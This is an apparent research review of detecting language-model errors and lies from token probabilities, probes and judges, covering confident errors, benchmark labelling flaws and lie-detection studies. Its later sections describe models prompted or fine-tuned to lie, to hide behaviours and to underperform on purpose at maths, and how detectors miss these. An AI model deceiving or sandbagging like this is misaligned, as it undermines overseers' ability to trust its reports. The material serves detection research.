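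Reasoning before answering also makes token probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,172 science questions. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 90.5 to 97.7 percent, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The two AUROCs aren't strictly comparable, since only about 27 errors remained after reasoning and they may have been the hardest to detect. This matters less in a larger test of academic questions, where the model still got more than 8 percent wrong and AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained specifically to reason, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 on the science questions.

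The best evidence on the cause comes from models that answer questions about images. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured ranking by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On 3,900 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mentioned the final answer, the ratio for the answer's probability was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. When they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same final answer, the ratio recovered to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

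Writing the conclusion in the reasoning pushes the answer's probability towards 1. Length doesn't explain the effect, since a short chain can state the conclusion as well as a long one. Welch and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower answer probabilities, probably because models write more about harder questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that the confidence reasoning models state in words also fell, along with their accuracy, as the chains grew longer.

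The effect also varies by task. Welch and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. On visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 80.3 percent, but the ratio for the answer's probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, so ranking answers by probability was almost the same as ordering them at random. On a set of expert-level questions, the ratio fell only from 0.450 to 0.357. None of these experiments used the leading reasoning models of 2026, and outside researchers can't run the test on those that don't return log-probabilities.

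The reasoning itself may still contain a usable signal. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured uncertainty along the whole chain and found that its profile strongly predicted whether the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem was correct. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of comparable models without reasoning, although forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer didn't reliably help.

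Welch and colleagues found that agreement between repeated runs was the most robust measure they tested. They sampled ten answers and calculated the share that matched the most common one. On the visual mathematics problems, the rejection ratio for this measure rose from 0.345 for the ordinary model to 0.767 for the one trained to reason. Agreement was less useful for identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where its ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.223 and reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

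## Errors made with high confidence

A likelihood score can flag an error only if the model gave the wrong answer a low probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, report an error that such a score would miss. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, correctly named Scholastic when they asked it who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the same question followed a paragraph in which a child asks for help with a school project, the model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

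Some confident errors repeat popular misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA. That doesn't explain the Harry Potter error, because the model had already given the right answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a common association from the training text can outweigh the part of the prompt that rules it out. Similarly, the association between Paris and France can outweigh the "not" in "The city of Paris is not in". Training text probably links Harry Potter to its author much more often than to its publisher.

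In their mathematical model, the prompt z activates a shortcut, which leads to the wrong answer y_s, and a correct path, which leads to y*. If π_s and π* are how often the two associations occur in the training text, then approximately

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ (π_s / π*) × P(y_s | z, shortcut) / P(y* | z, correct path)

If the shortcut association is 19 times as common as the correct one, and each leads to its own answer almost every time, the wrong answer gets a probability of about 0.95. The derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

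Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions in which one decisive fact separates two similar scientists, and tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. For many of the questions a model got wrong, it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. But error rates don't measure how much probability the models assigned to their wrong answers.

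### Testing whether the model has the answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and its successor, *HACK*, measure that probability with nearly the same procedure. Both test base and instruction-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The model first answers each question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as having the answer only if all six replies match the reference exactly. In *HACK*, the base models passed this test on about 66 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 31 to 35 percent of those in Natural Questions. On nearly all the other questions, all six replies were wrong.

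The model then answers the same questions after a different opening. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* uses the child's request and a story, written with deliberate typos, about two students, Alice and Bob, in which Bob only needs to get half the questions right. Simhi and colleagues added many more in *HACK*, including invented personas and instructions to be accurate. The 56 prompts in their "realistic" set are four requests for help, the Alice and Bob story, an instruction to give factual answers, and 50 paraphrases of that instruction.

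The models now gave wrong answers to 4 to 14 percent of the questions that had passed, depending on the model and opening. Even a request for truthful, "meticulously accurate" responses could cause an error. When given that instruction, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether the six-answer test measures knowledge by trying to correct the errors with steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on questions that had passed the test, and 5 to 7 percent of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the test, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

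Finally, they measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer in three ways. They took the probability of the answer's first token, skipping openers such as "The answer is", and the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. They also computed semantic entropy from samples at temperature 1.

### What the 9 to 43 percent is a share of

Simhi and colleagues call an error certain if its score is above a threshold T*, which they choose to minimise the number of misplaced answers:

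T* = the t that minimises (errors with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

In *HACK*, 9 to 43 percent of the errors were above the threshold. These are the percentages for Mistral-7B:

| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Tuned, TriviaQA | Tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
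| Gap to the next token | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

The figures of 9 to 43 percent are shares of the errors made on questions that had passed the six-answer test, not of all errors or all answers. Out of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the base Mistral model would pass the test on about 311. It would get about 28 of those wrong after a realistic prompt, and would be certain about roughly 11 of the 28 by first-token probability. It would fail all six attempts on about 642 questions, and the percentages don't cover errors on those.

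The share of errors counted as certain also depends on how many correct answers are used to calculate T*. Suppose 20 percent of errors fall above a threshold of 0.5 and 10 percent of correct answers fall below it, while for a threshold of 0.3 the figures are 35 and 4 percent. With 100 errors and 100 correct answers, 0.5 misplaces 30 answers and 0.3 misplaces 39, so T* is 0.5. With 100 errors and 2,000 correct answers, which is closer to the real ratio, 0.5 misplaces 220 and 0.3 misplaces 115, so T* is 0.3 and the share of certain errors rises from 20 to 35 percent. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of errors and correct answers to make the threshold stricter.

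Even so, an error can count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, with the child's request, T* was 0.5. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives examples of certain errors with probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for the base models and 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99 for the tuned ones. About 20 percent of the tuned Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so the evidence for confident errors is stronger for tuned models.

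Some of these examples may not be errors. One question asks what the number of different species in an area is called. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the Gemma model's answer, "species richness", is the standard term. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model named Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake. Correct answers marked wrong will often have a high probability, so they inflate the share of high-confidence errors. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 errors by hand in *HACK* and found one where exact matching had been too strict, but a check for rewordings of the reference answer could miss cases like these two.

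They also argue that high-certainty errors are a distinct group because they recur under different prompts. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under the child's request prompt and the Alice and Bob story prompt overlapped by 34.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. This shows that the errors aren't random noise. But the least certain errors overlapped by 28.9 percent, so recurrence is only weak evidence that the high-certainty ones are a distinct group.

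### A ceiling on AUROC and recall

Suppose a fraction h of a model's errors score exactly like correct answers, and every other error scores lower than all correct answers. In a random pair of one error and one correct answer, the error looks correct with probability h, and the detector then ranks it as more suspect half the time. Otherwise the detector always ranks the pair correctly. Therefore

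AUROC = h × 1/2 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h/2

Now set a threshold that flags a share a of the correct answers. It will flag the same share of the errors that look correct, along with all the others. The share of errors caught, or recall, is

recall = (1 − h) + h × a = 1 − h + ha

If h is 0.3, the AUROC is 0.85, and the maximum recall at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is 0.715.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. The percentages in *HACK* can't be used as h because they leave out errors on questions the model couldn't answer, and because an error above T* doesn't necessarily score like a typical correct answer. But a measured AUROC puts an upper limit on h. G-NLL averaged an AUROC of 0.72 in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, so h can be at most 0.56, and it is probably lower because the score also ranks other errors imperfectly.

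### Why asking again doesn't help

If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10), and semantic entropy will then be 0. The same is true of a right answer with a probability of 0.99. More samples would give a better estimate of the model's probabilities, but they wouldn't help distinguish the wrong answer from the right one, because the probabilities are the same in both cases.

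Sampling at a low temperature makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At temperature 1, ten samples all agree 35 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.988 and ten samples all agree 88 percent of the time. In line with this, Simhi and colleagues found more high-certainty errors in Mistral at temperature 0.5 than at 1, using semantic entropy to measure certainty.

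In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on errors that models repeat. They call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They compared these errors, and separately all other errors, with correct answers. The table gives average AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
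|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three scores on ordinary errors but did worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. This is largely because self-consistent errors are defined as those whose samples agree. If those errors always have an entropy of 0 and 90 percent of correct answers do too, the AUROC is 0.45, because the other 10 percent of correct answers have higher entropy than any of the errors. The drop in mean log-probability's performance is more informative, since Tan and colleagues didn't use that score to select the errors. It means that the model usually assigns high probability to an answer it repeats, whether or not the answer is true.

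A different model is more likely to disagree with a self-consistent error than another sample from the same model is. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore built a detector that also reads a second model's hidden states, which improved detection of self-consistent errors.

### Attempts to prevent confident errors

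One way to prevent errors is to have the model withhold an answer when its certainty is below the threshold T*. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested this with three measures of certainty: first-token probability, entropy over sampled answers, and the share of samples that differed from each other. All three missed a substantial share of the errors, and the last performed worst.

In *HACK*, they score each method by the share of certain errors it prevents:

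CM-Score = (certain errors prevented) / (all certain errors)

Methods that only changed the prompt, for example by asking the model to reflect on its answer, had the lowest certainty misalignment (CM) scores, where higher is better. Methods that withhold answers based on certainty did somewhat better, though a test made up of high-certainty errors puts them at a disadvantage. Probes on hidden states did better still, and training a probe on extra examples of high-certainty errors added a few more points. Simhi and colleagues still describe the problem as open.

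Rewording the question can help with some errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate errors that go away under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting from those that never do. They re-evaluated 14 published methods and found that attempts to correct answers worked far better on the first group. The definition partly explains this result, since an error belongs to that group only if such a change can fix it.

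Their test of whether a model has the answer is also much weaker than the six-answer test, because a single correct reply is enough. On the median question in the first group, Gemma answered correctly for 17 percent of 30 paraphrases, and Llama for 13 percent. A model with a 2 percent chance of guessing right on each attempt would have a 45 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent attempts. Some errors may therefore be in this group because the model guessed luckily, rather than because it knew the answer.

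### Larger and newer models

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but not clearly fewer confident ones. *HACK* found that the errors of Gemma-2-27B had about the same certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary errors fell sharply with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The fixed sampling temperature could partly explain this. If larger models assign higher probabilities to their top answers, more of their errors will match across all 15 samples and count as self-consistent.

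Confident errors may also make up a larger share of newer models' errors because these models say "I don't know" more often. Kim and colleagues argue that the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. By "confident" they mean that the answer's wording expresses no doubt, which doesn't guarantee a high token probability. But if models mainly decline to answer when their token probabilities are low, a larger share of the remaining errors could also have high likelihood scores.

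A model can become more reliable while a likelihood score catches a smaller share of its remaining errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 30 have the same distribution of likelihood scores as correct answers. A newer version declines to answer in 50 of the other 70 cases and changes nothing else. It makes 50 errors, and h, the share of errors that score like correct answers, rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The highest possible AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and the highest possible recall at a 5 percent false-alarm rate falls from 0.715 to 0.43.

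## Falsehoods the model was told or trained to produce

The confident errors above were not requested, but a model can also write something false because its prompt or training calls for it, even though it gives the correct answer elsewhere. The likelihood score is poorly suited to detecting these lies because it measures an answer's probability given the preceding text, which often includes the reason to lie.

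### One question under two prompts

Suppose a model gives these made-up probabilities to its answer after two different instructions:

| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | After "Answer truthfully" | After "Tell a lie" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Sydney | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.06 |

"Sydney" has a log-probability of −3.51 after the truthful prompt, which almost any threshold would flag, but −0.36 after the lying prompt. An honest answer to a harder question, with a probability of 0.5, scores −0.69, so the detector would rate it as more likely to be false than the lie. If the model ignored the instruction to lie and wrote "Canberra", the detector would flag this true answer because its score is −3.22.

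In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to lie about the capital of France, and it answered "New York City". They used only questions the model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. They generated the lies at temperature 0, so each token of a lie was the model's top choice after the prompt to lie, although this doesn't show how probable those tokens were.

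A prompt can lead a model to answer falsely without mentioning lying. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, collected two-option questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the prompt was neutral but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. The model answered at temperature 0, so the wrong letter must have been more probable than the correct one. If the two letters share nearly all the probability, the wrong one has a log-probability above about −0.69.

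A likelihood score might still catch some lies, because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model spread its probability evenly over 20 false capitals, each would have a log-likelihood of −3.00. But an honest answer to "Name a city in Australia" could score just as low, and a lie in response to a yes-or-no question could score high because there is only one false answer.

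One possible repair is to score the same answer again without the instruction:

R = ln P(answer | instruction, question) − ln P(answer | question)

If the plain question gives the same probabilities as the truthful prompt, R is 3.15 for the lie "Sydney" and 0 for an honest "Canberra". But someone has to work out which part of the prompt to remove, and removing text can remove facts needed for the answer. If a user writes that she has a dog named Biscuit and then asks for the dog's name, the true answer has a large R. When a model tends to lie because of its training, the prompt contains nothing to remove.

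### Probabilities of the replies to follow-up questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced a detector that uses output probabilities without scoring the suspect statement. After the statement, they ask the model 48 fixed yes/no questions. Some are about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", and some are factual, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" Others have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They ask each question separately, resetting the conversation in between. For question i, the detector can record

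d_i = ln P(yes | conversation, question i) − ln P(no | conversation, question i)

A logistic classifier then turns a weighted sum of the 48 differences into a probability that the statement was a lie. A simpler version uses only the text of each reply. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.30 after an honest answer and 0.40 after a lie, with the remaining probability on "no". The most likely reply is "no" in both cases, but d_i rises from −0.85 to −0.41, so only the version with log-probabilities can use the difference.

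They trained the classifier on prompted lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then applied it to other kinds of lies without retraining. These are its AUROCs with two of the three groups of questions:

| Lies tested | About lying, log-probabilities | About lying, text | No clear answer, log-probabilities | No clear answer, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
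| On one topic only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| To reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| To agree with the user | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| By other models, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| By models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Log-probabilities usually helped detect lies, and helped most with lies on one topic. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" didn't help, because it never answered yes.

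This classifier's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96, rather than whether its earlier answers were false. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. It can therefore raise a false alarm for a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet, and miss a lie if the model is then told to be truthful. It would also miss most ordinary errors, which the likelihood score can sometimes catch.

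### Lies from prompts and lies from training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute compared a version of this classifier with three other detectors. Their first test used prompted lies by 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

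The log-probability classifier used the differences between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The Apollo probe, from earlier work, averaged its score over the tokens of the reply. The new Did-You-Lie probe used the hidden state at the model's yes/no answer to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The last detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and reply but not the system prompt with the instruction to lie.

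The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.50. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, this may be partly because some models gave it no reasoning to read. Its four lowest scores, all 0.60 or below, were for Llama 3.3 and older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

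For this set of questions, training the follow-up classifier on hidden states instead of log-probabilities didn't improve its detection of prompted lies. Its median balanced accuracy across 20 models was 0.76 with hidden states and 0.81 with log-probabilities.

Trained lies are harder to study because it is less clear that the model still has the correct answer. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have adopted that belief, or might produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

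They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the base model's reasoning and answers under it, and used GPT-5.5 to make small edits to these transcripts for consistency. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts. One model treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. The detectors had to separate the models' denials of such behaviours from their honest answers to similar questions, such as questions about the user's age.

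To check for the hidden belief, Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed it. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike the training data, such as translating a sentence into French, which can require choosing a masculine or feminine form for the speaker. Among the models with a hidden belief about gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60 percent of such cases and the newer one in 78 percent. On 94 percent of new maths questions, the models that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so.

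| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability classifier | Yes/no probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Hidden states across the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Hidden state at the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge | Reasoning and reply | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

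(The judge's figures for prompted lies are for the two original Qwen models, and the others are medians.)

The log-probability classifier fell to chance, but the drop may have been smaller than the table suggests. In Cooney and colleagues' per-model results, it scored 0.76 and 0.80 for the two original Qwen models, below the median of 0.85.

Part of the failure comes from the threshold. For every detector except the judge, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests. The log-probability classifier's AUROC was 0.62 on trained lies, down from 0.93 on prompted ones, so its scores still contained a little information that was lost at this threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.75, even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance.

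Cooney and colleagues also gave an original Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender, without any fine-tuning. The log-probability classifier still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.51, so training isn't the only reason for the drop. This result suggests that the classifier can't detect this kind of lie even when a prompt causes it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does seem to explain the probe's decline.

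The judge had an advantage because it read the same kind of reasoning that Cooney and colleagues had used to verify the lies. Its score of 0.82 therefore doesn't show how well it would do with a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its deception. Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers can only include lies that they have some way to detect.

### Doubtful labels in LIARS' BENCH

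LIARS' BENCH (Kretschmar et al., 2025) also covers prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that it tested the log-probability classifier and Apollo-style probes, and that both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings.

Some of those low scores may reflect bad labels. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous-science question correctly under harmless framings and incorrectly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answer key for Llama 3.3's responses. The reviewing model disagreed with the key for 34 percent of the responses labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If the label was wrong in every one of these cases, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. The reviewing model can also be wrong, so this figure is only a rough guide.

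### Asking the model about its own statements

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Wang and colleagues quoted a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asked for a written score, up to 100, for how likely the conversation was to contain a false statement. This resembles P(True), but it works with any commercial model because it needs only text, not token probabilities. They tried it in five settings, two with the released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three with Claude models fine-tuned to lie or conceal something.

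The average AUROC was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model for honesty on unrelated examples and prompted it to be honest. Quoting the conversation worked better than asking a follow-up question within it. Training a model to lie in one context evidently didn't always teach it to defend the lie in another, though Wang and colleagues made little effort to build models that would. Most of the detectors flagged about 5 percent of replies to ordinary requests, and some of those replies contained inaccuracies.

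In Anthropic's 2026 study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues used a method closer to one based on output probabilities. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no. They presumably ranked answers by the letters' probabilities, since AUROC needs a graded score. They also tested prompts that ask for a written score from 1 to 100.

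Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting alone. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned surface features, such as agreement with the user, instead of anything common to all lies. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. But GPT-5 set the final labels, changing about a quarter of them, so the high scores could partly reflect a tendency of large models to label the same statements as lies.

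### A competition to detect lies

In its *aletheia retrospective*, the research group EleutherAI describes a July 2026 contest it competed in, where 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Across two validation datasets, a baseline that asked unrelated questions had an average AUROC of 0.567, and one that asked the model to evaluate itself had 0.513. The organisers classed both as black-box methods, so the baselines presumably used the suspect model's text and not its probabilities. A separate model acting as a judge averaged 0.758 but was close to chance on the harder dataset.

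EleutherAI's own entries relied mainly on a better-designed judge, which answered the question itself before assessing the suspect model's claims. This judge reached an average AUROC of 0.926. For a second entry, EleutherAI also asked the suspect model, in a new conversation, whether its reply had been accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". Giving this score equal weight, and using a probe in a few cases, raised the average to 0.945, although AUROC fell in one of the six combinations of model and dataset. The results don't separate the effect of the output probabilities from that of the probe.

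The judge's success may come more from checking facts than from recognising lies. EleutherAI collected 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly in five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted the label even better, at about 0.82, probably because models tend to learn the same facts. When the denials were about the model itself rather than facts in the world, detection fell to chance.

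## Testing the baseline: labels, benchmarks and controls

Published AUROCs for the plain likelihood score range from just below 0.5 to above 0.9, and much of that spread comes from how researchers ran their tests. A sound test has four steps:

1. Have the model answer each question in its own words, with no candidate answers in the prompt, and save the token log-probabilities.
2. Label each answer as correct, false or a refusal, and have people check a sample of the labels.
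3. Score the same answers with trivial controls, such as answer length, which use no information about the facts.
4. Report AUROC with an interval, along with the share of false answers caught at a low false-alarm rate.

### Whose answers the detector scores

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six question-and-answer collections, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. Four of the collections pair each question with a correct and a false answer prepared in advance. The paper reports that both answers appear in the prompt, so a detector can pick up clues from the wording. The other two collections, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain freely generated answers that people or software labelled afterwards.

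The control that measures clues in the wording doesn't use a language model. It compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight. The table shows AUROCs for this control and three detectors. One of these, SAPLMA, is an earlier probe that reads the last token's hidden state at one layer. Unlike the mean log-probability, it learns from labelled answers in the same collection.

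| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal questions | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Text similarity (control) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not given | 0.77 |

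Text similarity to the reference answer alone reached 0.98 on HaluEval, whose false answers came from ChatGPT. A detector could make this comparison only if its input included the reference answer, so the control measures what a detector could learn from such a prompt but doesn't show that any detector learned it. DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu built from the changes in hidden states between layers, provides more direct evidence. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 on answers the model generated itself.

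The mean log-probability scored close to 0.5 everywhere, even where the wording revealed the label, probably because Llama hadn't written the text. Each collection has a fixed number of correct and false answers. HaluBench, for example, has 250 of each, and the study ran twelve models on it. If each model had written its own answers, those counts would have varied between models.

Li and colleagues tested the same Llama model on answers it had written itself. Perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as the mean log-probability does, scored 0.80 on questions from HaluEval and 0.66 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 in PARALLAX. It also scored 0.79 on TriviaQA. The prompts and labels differed too, so the gap may not be due only to who wrote the answers. Still, PARALLAX tested the mean log-probability on sentences the model hadn't written, so its results are weak evidence about how well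 the score detects a model's own errors.

The classifier in the second row uses several statistics of the token log-probabilities, including their minimum, variance and trend over the answer. It scored 0.76 on HaluBench, where the mean log-probability scored 0.56, so averaging discarded useful information. The classifier may have been responding to wording, though, since text similarity scored about the same.

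PARALLAX also contradicts itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their main table has a 0.78, for a probe that measures how much hidden states vary between samples. The text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in that table and about 0.50 in a figure. The table is probably right, because PARALLAX also reports that DRIFT's 0.915 beat the control by 0.144. If so, HaluBench's labels can be predicted fairly well from wording alone, and the SAPLMA probe's 0.91 isn't a clean measure of what hidden states contain. DRIFT's own AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The reported values for the mean log-probability are more consistent, differing by at most about 0.03.

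### Labels that depend on length

Many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that was designed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing other words in between. If P is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and R is the share of the reference's words, then

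ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule labels an answer false if its F1 score for word overlap with the reference answer is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29 and is labeled false. With a one-word reference, the rule labels every answer of six or more words false.

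*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, gives an example of a wrong answer that is labelled correct. The answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

They compared word-overlap labels with those of a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which sees the question, the reference and the answer. The models had instructions to answer briefly but often wrote more than they needed to. These are the results without example answers in the prompt:

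| Model and questions | Correct, by overlap | Correct, by judge | Perplexity AUROC, overlap | Perplexity AUROC, judge | Length AUROC, overlap | Length AUROC, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.929 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
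| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity looks like a good detector with word-overlap labels, scoring 0.852, and a poor one with the judge's labels, scoring 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9 percent because they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives 31 percent. Guessing scores 0.5, so a more informative measure is perplexity's margin over guessing, which shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. For Llama on TriviaQA, however, perplexity did better with the judge's labels.

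The 0.852 may not even mean that high perplexity indicated an error. None of the 216 AUROCs in their full results is below 0.5, although many are close to it, which suggests that they reversed a score's direction whenever that raised its AUROC. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.42, perhaps because they contained more predictable filler. If word overlap labels the long answers false, the "false" answers will have low perplexity, whereas the detector treats high perplexity as the sign of an error. The 0.852 could then be an AUROC of 0.148 with the score's direction reversed.

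Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new claims. With word-overlap labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. Putting five short example answers in the prompt was more useful, because it brought the overlap and judge labels closer together. For Llama on NQ-Open, overlap then marked 28 percent of answers correct and the judge 29 percent. But for Mistral, perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.804 to 0.632 when they switched to the judge's labels.

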